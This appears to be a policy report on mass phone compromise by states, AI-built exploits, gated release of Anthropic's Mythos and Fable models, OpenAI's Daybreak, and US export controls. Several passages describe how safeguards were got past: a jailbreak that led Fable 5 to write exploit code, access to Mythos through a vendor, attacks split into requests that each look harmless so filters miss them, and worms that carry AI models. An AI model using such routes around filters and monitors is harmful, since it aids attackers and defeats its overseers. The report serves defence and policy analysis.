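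Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, gave the US Congress a much higher estimate of 1 to 2 million systems. Neino ran Kryptos Logic, the security company that stopped the WannaCry worm. Its staff registered an odd web address that they had noticed the worm looking up before it did any damage, and the worm then stopped locking computers. Neino extrapolated the higher figure from infection attempts that the company saw afterwards. The lower figure could easily leave out computers whose owners never reported an infection.

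Kryptos Logic blocked another 60 million infection attempts over the next month, and Neino thought these could have hit at least 10 to 15 million systems. The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of computers, since a single American hospital produced about 275,000 attempts in two days. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reports that more than 630,000 internet addresses contacted the kill switch in one later week. The number of computers could be higher or lower, because a whole office can share one address and one computer can use several.

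WannaCry could spread only where computers accepted connections from infected machines. In the English health service, every infected organisation had computers with unpatched or outdated versions of Windows. The National Audit Office found that proper firewall settings would have protected these organisations even without the patch. The worm locked 34 hospital trusts out of devices. Another 46 trusts were disrupted without being infected, some because they shut down their email as a precaution. A count of compromised devices can therefore understate the disruption.

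Phones rarely accept connections from unknown devices, so a phone worm would probably have to spread through a messaging app. It would use an exploit that ran when a message arrived, then send itself to the victim's contacts. The company that runs the app could try to block those messages for all users at once.

Cheap connected devices are easier targets for a worm, as the Mirai botnet showed. Mirai could try only the passwords its creators had given it, but a worm that contained an AI model could look for new ways in. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research suggests small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across poorly secured gadgets. Many of these gadgets probably have too little memory to run even a small model, but a worm could run the model on those with enough memory and attack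 the rest from there.

### Update and management systems

An attacker may need only one break-in to compromise many devices if a single system installs or controls their software. In 2015, unknown hackers added malicious code to a copy of Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps, and posted links to it on developer forums. Many Chinese developers used this version because it downloaded faster than Apple's. The apps they built with it contained the malicious code, called XcodeGhost. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that at least two of these apps passed Apple's review.

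The number of people affected became public years later, when a lawsuit revealed Apple's internal emails. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes an Apple manager's count of 128 million customers who had downloaded the affected apps, which numbered more than 2,500. About 55% of the customers were in China, and 18 million were in the United States.

The figure of 128 million counts customers, some of whom own several devices. The manager labelled it "LTD", which probably stands for "life to date", in which case it also includes people who downloaded the apps before the hackers' code got into them. The code ran inside each app's sandbox, so the hackers did not control the phones. The code could collect details such as the phone's name and type, and Apple said it knew of no malicious use.

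#### The wiping of Stryker's devices

On March 11, 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of computers and phones used by employees of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. They took over an administrator's account, created a more powerful one, and then sent an erase command through Microsoft Intune, the program Stryker used to manage its devices. This meant they didn't need an exploit for any of the devices.

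The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 Stryker systems, and The Record's *Stryker says malware was involved in recent cyberattack as production lines reopen* repeats that number as fact. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, cites a source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000, all within three hours. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) give no number.

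The lower figure is easier to believe. Stryker has a little over 53,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about one and a half per employee, while 200,000 would be nearly four. The attackers' claim also included servers, so the two figures may not cover the same things. A security executive quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* advised caution because groups like this one often exaggerate.

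The Stryker attack wiped about one device for every 1,600 people XcodeGhost affected, but it did far more harm. Stryker's chief executive said the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", MarketBeat reported. Its sales grew by 2.6% that quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. US prosecutors said the attack had interfered with emergency care in Maryland hospitals. Some employees also lost photos and other data from personal phones they had enrolled in the system for work, according to Security Risk Advisors (2026).

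A management system can control only the devices enrolled in it, so this attack did not spread beyond one company. CISA (2026) advised organisations to adopt a fairly simple defence, requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. An attacker would then have to take over two accounts.

An attack can also combine an update system with a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself between computers. In 2017, Russian hackers hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to install NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data. *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the worldwide damage at over $10 billion (Withers, 2025).

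The largest systems are the ones Apple and Google use to update phones. An attacker would have to get into them and also produce an update that phones accept as genuine. As far as is publicly known, nobody has taken over phones this way.

### A simple model

A short calculation shows how the number of compromised phones depends on reach, patching and time. Suppose V devices are vulnerable when a campaign starts. Each day, a vulnerable device has a chance h of being one that the attacker reaches and infects. Owners take T days on average to install the patch, and someone stops the campaign after D days. The number of devices compromised is then

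C = V × h/(h + 1/T) × (1 − e^(−(h + 1/T)D)).

The attacker infects each vulnerable, uninfected phone at a rate of h per day, and its owner patches it at a rate of 1/T per day. The last part of the formula gives the share of phones infected or patched by day D. The fraction before it gives the share of those that the attacker infected before the owner could patch them.

For V, take the 221.5 million iPhones that iVerify estimated were vulnerable to DarkSword, and assume that T is 60 and D is 30. If h is 0.0005, the attacker infects one vulnerable phone in 2,000 each day. The fraction is then about 0.029 and the last part about 0.40, so C is about 2.6 million. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change:

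| Scenario | V | h | T | D | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 221.5 million | 0.0005 | 60 | 30 | 2.6 million |
| Owners patch four times as fast | 221.5 million | 0.0005 | 15 | 30 | 1.4 million |
| Someone stops the campaign after a week | 221.5 million | 0.0005 | 60 | 7 | 0.7 million |
| A hundred times the reach | 221.5 million | 0.05 | 60 | 30 | 144 million |
| Zero-day on every iPhone | 1.56 billion | 0.0005 | No patch | 30 | 23 million |
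| Zero-day and a hundred times the reach | 1.56 billion | 0.05 | No patch | 30 | 1.2 billion |

Only V comes from an outside estimate, and the other numbers are assumptions. V is uncertain too. SecurityWeek's *‘DarkSword’ iOS Exploit Kit Used by State-Sponsored Hackers, Spyware Vendors* also reports a higher iVerify estimate of about 296 million, which assumes that every version of iOS 18 is vulnerable. Using that estimate raises the first result from 2.6 million to 3.5 million. The uncertainty about h matters much more, because h could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

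Reach therefore matters most, and real audiences give some idea of what is plausible. If visitors are typical iPhone owners and every attempt on a vulnerable phone works, an h of 0.0005 requires about 780,000 different iPhones to visit an infected page each day. The websites that DeadTag could redirect got about 4.5 million visits a day, from all kinds of devices and with many repeat visitors. Even the low value of h would therefore mean a very large criminal operation. The high value requires 78 million different iPhones a day, which only the biggest websites, apps and advertising networks reach.

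An attack of that size would also be hard to hide, so a high h probably comes with a low D. Stopping the campaign in the fourth row after one day would cut the total from 144 million to about 11 million.

The model also treats all phones alike, although some people open an infected site every day and others never will, so it overstates the total when h is high. It counts every phone compromised during the campaign, but DarkSword's Russian users copied data and left within minutes, so they would have controlled far fewer phones at any one moment. The formula doesn't suit worms, because h rises as infected devices join the attack, or management systems, because nearly every enrolled device that is switched on can receive the command at once.

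### What AI changes

AI probably affects this calculation most through V, because an attacker who builds exploits faster can start when more phones are unpatched. If owners take 60 days on average to patch, about 95% of phones are still vulnerable three days after a patch comes out. An attacker with a working exploit by then could target nearly 1.5 billion vulnerable iPhones instead of 221.5 million. With the low reach from the first row, about 17 million phones would be compromised instead of 2.6 million.

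A model that finds more flaws also helps an attacker keep going after one is patched, because the attacker can have another ready. If a team can attack iPhones, several brands of Android phone and home routers at the same time, the number of devices it can compromise is the total across all of them. Each type of device needs its own exploits, so AI saves the most expert labour when a team targets several types.

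AI can also sort the stolen data, a change the formula doesn't include. No spy agency has enough analysts to do that for millions of phones. If each phone held a million tokens of messages, and a model could read them for a dollar, sorting the messages from 2.6 million phones would cost $2.6 million. A state could afford that, so it would have one less reason to attack only a few chosen people.

AI does less to increase h. It can help attackers break into websites, as exploit_agent did, but it can't make more people visit them. But it may increase h when an attack needs someone to click. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI, according to Jiwon Lim's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

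Attackers still need servers to deliver the exploits and collect the data. If 2.6 million phones each sent one gigabyte over a month, the servers would receive an average of about 8 gigabits per second. The attackers could divide this traffic between many servers, but investigators could find or seize any of them. AI agents can rent and configure new servers quickly, but their activity has so far tended to be conspicuous, which makes a long campaign harder to hide.

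### What a state would want from mass access

Spying, the most obvious use, doesn't necessarily require hacking phones. In November 2024, Senator Mike Rounds said that Chinese hackers could read any American's texts and listen to any American's calls, according to BizPac Review's *Sen. Rounds says Chinese hackers can now spy* (2024). He was referring to Salt Typhoon, which had broken into AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. His claim was about the companies' networks, so it isn't evidence that anyone can take over every phone. Hacking the phones themselves would also give access to encrypted messages, photos and the microphone.

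A state might also want access before a war. Withers notes that American intelligence agencies believe Chinese hackers have prepared footholds in critical infrastructure for use in a major crisis. Access to officials' and soldiers' phones could reveal where troops are, or let an invader cut off communications at a decisive moment. An online essay, *Non-Technical Preparation for Hacker-AI and Cyberwar 2.0+*, describes a far more extreme scenario in which China uses AI hacking to replace Taiwan's leaders and then watch all 23 million inhabitants. The essay simply assumes that China has the necessary technical skill, which is the part most in doubt.

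Attackers can cause disruption without long-term access, as the Stryker attack shows. The Justice Department says Handala, the group that claimed the attack, is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. Handala called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies.

Coercion would mean threatening to use the access unless the victim gives in. Days before the Stryker attack, Handala published names of people it said worked for the Israeli military and told them that an iPhone was no protection. A government that threatens to disable a country's phones may not be believed without proof, but switching some of them off to prove its control would show defenders what to look for.

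These aims also conflict. A spy agency wants phones to keep working normally, so it would have good reason to oppose a plan to wipe them.

### Why a state may hold back

Using an exploit on many devices tends to end the access it provides, because once it is discovered, the vendor can patch the flaw and other governments can study the code. A state with an exploit for the newest iPhones may get more from reading one minister's messages for two years than from reading everyone's for two weeks. States have less reason to limit their targets if AI makes exploits easy to replace.

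An attack may also hit the state's own people or friendly countries. WannaCry, which the United States blamed on North Korea, damaged government systems in Russia and India, according to The Hill's *WH*. This is mainly a problem with worms. An attacker who uses websites can check a visitor's location and spare the state's own citizens, although other hackers may later use the same exploit against those citizens.

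Even a well-aimed attack can harm the attacker's economy. Alex Wang and Angela Huyue Zhang argue in an essay on interest.co.nz that damage from a major attack on one large country would spread to others. In their example, an attack that paralyses China's energy system and closes its factories leaves other countries short of medicines and industrial parts. By the same logic, a collapse in American trade would hurt China, but North Korea would suffer far less because it trades little.

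Fear of retaliation varies just as much. After the Stryker attack, the United States seized four websites and pointed to an existing reward of up to $10 million for information about state hackers. It was already at war with Iran, so it had few milder threats left to make. WHYY's *US short of options to punish North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack* describes the same difficulty in 2017, when North Korea was already under such heavy sanctions that the United States had few left to impose.

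A mass attack on phones would probably provoke a much stronger response than either of those, if the victim could identify the attacker. AI may make that harder. CSIS points out that AI-written code and messages show fewer of the personal habits that investigators use to identify hackers. It also cites CrowdStrike's view that AI helps moderately resourced attackers most, such as North Korea. If that is right, some of the states that gain the most from AI also have the least reason to hold back.

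### Are "every phone" scenarios realistic?

One argument for taking such scenarios seriously is that nearly all phones run one of two operating systems, so a few flaws can expose a large share of the world's phones. iVerify's *DarkSword Exploit* (2026) concludes that mass surveillance of iPhones is "highly feasible" because professional exploit kits have spread to less skilled attackers. The leaks and the criminal campaigns that followed support its point.

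They also argue that AI removes the shortage of people. Withers notes that cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that sophisticated attacks require. AI could remove that limit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which draws on conversations with AI executives and officials, argues more bluntly that attackers can now grow "simply with more compute". Walden (2026), in *Former national cyber director*, warned that Mythos can hack nearly anything and that the United States isn't ready. Together with a hijacked script or app that hundreds of millions of people use, these changes would supply everything a mass attack needs.

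Lim, the clearest sceptic, argues in an article for CSIS that fears of AI-driven attacks are understandable but "misplaced", because AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper. Lim warns governments against designing policy around speculative worst cases, and notes that Mythos's most serious exploits were chains, in which every link gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. The model gives another reason for doubt, because to compromise most of the world's iPhones, an attacker would need a zero-day chain that works on all of them, a way to reach 78 million different iPhones a day, and a month in which nobody stops the attack.

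Part of Lim's case is now out of date. Writing soon after the Mythos announcement in April, Lim called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", but by November both Artex and exploit_agent had been used on real targets. Neither gave its users a new way to reach phones, though, and the case against "every phone" being compromised at once depends more on attackers' ability to reach phones than on what AI can do.

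Attackers could realistically compromise a few million phones in one campaign with methods they already use. A state could plausibly compromise tens of millions if it built an exploit within days of a patch and reached as many people as the biggest criminal operations do. To compromise hundreds of millions, it would probably have to hijack a hugely popular app, advertising network or update system and still get past the phones' other defences. XcodeGhost reached phones on that scale without controlling them, while DarkSword gave its users control of phones but reached far fewer.

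## Controlling who may use the strongest models

AI adds most to a mass attack by producing exploits quickly, so developers try to keep their best exploit-building models away from attackers. Their main method is gated release, in which the developer tests a new model, holds it back or adds safeguards, then admits users it has checked, monitors what they do and gradually lets in more. Under verified access, only people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use a model's full hacking abilities.

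### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because its tests had shown how well the model could write exploits. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all phones, so even a short list of partners can help protect billions of devices if owners install the fixes.

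Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join the project once they met its security requirements. Many were in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the newcomers, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

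In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other company that had. A week later it released two versions of one such model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that block most hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved Glasswing partners.

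Anthropic managed this partly by deliberately making Fable 5's filters broad enough to block many harmless requests too. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions.

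In August, Anthropic began letting some business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them direct access to the model. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't ask for an exploit, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This is safer than direct access, though a list of unpatched flaws would still help an attacker who managed to submit someone else's code.

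### The current terms

Anthropic opened Mythos to many more applicants on October 6, when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access. The new programme absorbed Glasswing, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). By the end of November, verified American public-sector security teams could also use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

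OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. The scheme has two levels above ordinary use. Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, while Red adds models trained specially for hacking. Some newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their ordinary safeguards even for Blue users.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages set these terms:

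| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity check, secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Background checks, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
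| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with general models | Identity check and hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Separate approval, stronger checks |

Even users with Specialized Access may not use Claude for mass destruction of data or devices, or to cause physical damage.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) said on September 3 that thousands of people in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak. A company can have several workspaces, so the number of separate organisations may be lower. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, and Anthropic's terms give no figure for the expanded programme. Both schemes are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic estimates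 will probably need the most advanced tools.

### What the checks can catch

#### Identity

Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration number, and those that want to build exploits must also show evidence of real security work, such as staff with recognised qualifications. These checks should stop most resellers who open accounts with false names and stolen cards.

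Vetting would be much less effective against a state that employs real security experts or controls a real security company. One of the GTG-10007 operators had interned at a Chinese security firm, so experience in the field doesn't rule out malicious hacking. Anthropic also relies partly on applicant organisations' word about their own security measures.

A spy could also steal an approved user's access. Anthropic therefore requires participants to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop allowing long-lived keys at the Defense level. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Under a seven-day limit, it would have worked for one week at most. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

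The checks can also fail. OpenAI removed some individual Blue users' access after finding a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It doesn't say how many people this affected, or that any of them had misused the models. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its identity and purpose checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Giving access to the wrong person matters most at the Red level, where an impostor would rarely be refused help with advanced attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to requests for such help. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red users get, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so Blue access would give an impostor little extra help with these attacks.

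#### Filters and bans

The filters are smaller AI models that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters block clearly harmful requests, such as one for an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones that a defender might also make, such as one to find flaws in a program. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to attempts to trick it past its safeguards.

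A filter can also miss an attack split into requests that each look harmless, as GTG-1002's was. A developer has to compare many requests over time to spot such an attack, so Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data. It exempts some organisations, which makes misuse at those organisations harder to notice.

Developers can't ban everyone who sets off a filter. Suppose one session in 10,000 is part of an attack and the filter blocks 5% of all sessions. Out of every 10,000 sessions, the filter would block 499 innocent ones even if it caught the attack. The developer then has to look at the accounts' histories to work out which user is dangerous.

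Providers usually ban hackers after the model has already helped them to some extent. Banning an ordinary account may also achieve little, as when the operators affiliated with Alibaba moved their traffic to other accounts. A ban is harder to get around in a verified programme, because the hacker needs another identity that can pass the checks.

### What a clean record can prove

Anthropic's September review of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with the safeguards and access rules having worked, but there are other explanations.

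Attackers had much less time with the new models than with Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February. Fable 5 came out on June 9, but Anthropic suspended it three days later because of an American export order and did not restore it until July 1. By the end of August, the public had had it for only about two months. Mythos was available for longer, but only to a few organisations. Attackers may also have seen no need for anything stronger than Opus 4.6 to guess passwords or exploit old flaws.

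The finding also depends on how much misuse Anthropic would notice. If it detects each hacking campaign with probability p, and n campaigns took place, the chance that it finds none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With three campaigns and a detection rate of 80%, that chance is under 1%, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were fewer than three. With a detection rate of 20%, the chance is 51%, and finding none would be very weak evidence. Anthropic can't easily measure its detection rate, because it doesn't know what it missed. Outside testers could help estimate it by running mock attacks without telling the staff who look for misuse.

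The review has one exception, a case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Someone Anthropic wanted to keep out therefore got access, although the company found no hacking. Given that lack of hacking, Anthropic's restrictions probably made its strongest models less useful to hackers. But the review provides little evidence of whether hackers attacked fewer people, since they could use Opus or another company's model.

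### Access through a vendor

In Glasswing's best-known failure, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published in the spring. The article doesn't identify the group or describe how the incident ended. Anthropic's September review covers the same period, so its finding suggests that the company detected no malicious hacking by the group using Mythos.

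This kind of failure becomes more likely as access widens, because a state needs to get in through only one partner or supplier. If we assume that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. An intruder who gets in this way still sends requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can cut off access once it notices, which it could not do if the intruder had stolen the weights.

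### The American testing scheme

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a role for the government in gated release. Agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates models above the threshold as "covered frontier models".

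Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Under this scheme, the government could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Apple and Google did. The order says the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

Companies have reasons to take part anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, point out that those that refuse may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. In late June, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance hacking ability and to their safeguards.

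The White House said in early August that its framework for testing AI models was finished, but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the framework itself was still not public, although it isn't classified. The NSA, which has a central part in the testing, wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were participating.

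A good reason to keep the tests secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is low enough, or whether the government has ever persuaded a company to delay a model. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit over the secrecy. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that others can verify.

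The NSA spies on foreign countries as well as protecting American networks, so other governments may suspect that it will use its early access to look for flaws in their systems.

#### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI gave the institute and CAISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, to evaluate the model's hacking abilities and safeguards. The British institute publishes some of its results, as it did with Kimi K3, so outsiders can learn more from its work than from the classified American tests.

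The European Union relies more on law. Its AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and sets large penalties for violations. As Levi and colleagues describe them, neither the British nor the European system decides which defenders get a new model first. A European hospital or phone maker that wants early access still depends on American companies, and sometimes on the American government.

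### Who decides, and who is left out

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. AI companies now help decide which security firms can offer the best protection, and they make money from the models they ration. A company could favour large customers over a small charity whose software is on millions of devices. Anthropic has published its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

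Giving the government a say in who gets access partly answers this objection, and the US government has already had one. Just Security reports that the Trump administration resisted a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing. In late June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). A government is more accountable to its own voters than a company is, but it is not accountable to people in other countries. Just Security notes that European allies had been sidelined and were questioning why a private American company should make decisions that affect their security.

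Small organisations, such as schools, hospitals and water companies, often have old equipment and few security staff. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months, starting in the United States, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Letting individuals apply also helps the volunteers who maintain such software. But a water company with no security team needs someone to act on the model's findings, so training and technical help may matter more to it than access.

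Companies in rival states are likely to remain excluded. That can hurt people elsewhere, because Chinese manufacturers sell phones, cameras and routers around the world. If they can't use the best models to find their own flaws, their customers stay exposed for longer. The risk of giving them access is that, under China's reporting rule, the flaws they found could reach a spy agency before customers got the fixes. Giving them only the results of a scan would keep them from using the model, but it wouldn't remove that risk.

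Finally, restrictions on closed models only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, because open-weight models catch up within months. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Just Security argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with dangerous abilities has them, including Chinese models, and that this would take regulation and negotiation.

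Supporters of gated release accept that it is temporary. They want defenders to use the delay to find and fix flaws first, and partners such as Apple and Google got a head start of several months. But independent researchers couldn't apply for access to Mythos until six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, those researchers had only a few weeks before attackers could download a similar model.

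## Export controls and other legal limits on models, chips and copying

Gated release relies on the developer's judgement, which a government may not trust. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use either model. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone.

### The June order

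The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

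Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told the same outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable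 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks compared its result to a working cyber weapon, and FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had used it to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. The government published no evidence for this at the time. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep that ability from anyone. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had produced, and someone who kept trying might have got more out of the jailbreak.

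Officials may have had another reason. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. If the report was right, the government had a more serious worry than the jailbreak, though taking Fable 5 away from the public was an indirect response.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, though it had fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

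#### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its reports on hackers before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, in addition to the early access to new models described above.

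These commitments are voluntary, and it is unclear how much they mattered. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that officials didn't explain which changes had persuaded them.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began writing a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would be more useful if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

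### Is using a model an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

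The second ground concerns particular countries and users, but the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian programmer or a British safety tester. Mayer Brown, an American law firm, accepts that concerns about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

The order also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive only its answers, not its weights.

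In opinions about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that this sort of remote use was not an export. The three opinions were still on its website in June.

The government could argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because the rival could use the model's answers to copy it through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat ordinary software that way. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export of this kind. There seems to be little reason to treat the possibility of distillation differently.

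Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, and an answer containing attack code might qualify. The Harvard essay replies that the order named the two models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein called the government's legal position plausible, but wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay's more sceptical conclusion is more persuasive because it is based on the letter's text.

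No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian programmers working from Canada, sued on June 23 and called the harm to its business "existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The government could therefore try the same approach again, and a company that lost access would have to file a new case.

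#### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a security risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In August a judge found the Pentagon's earlier measures "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

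There is also evidence against a purely personal motive. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received an order.

### Allies who can lose access

The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a warning to every country without a frontier developer. They argue that strong models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can withdraw them without notice or published criteria, even from allies. France's president said that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

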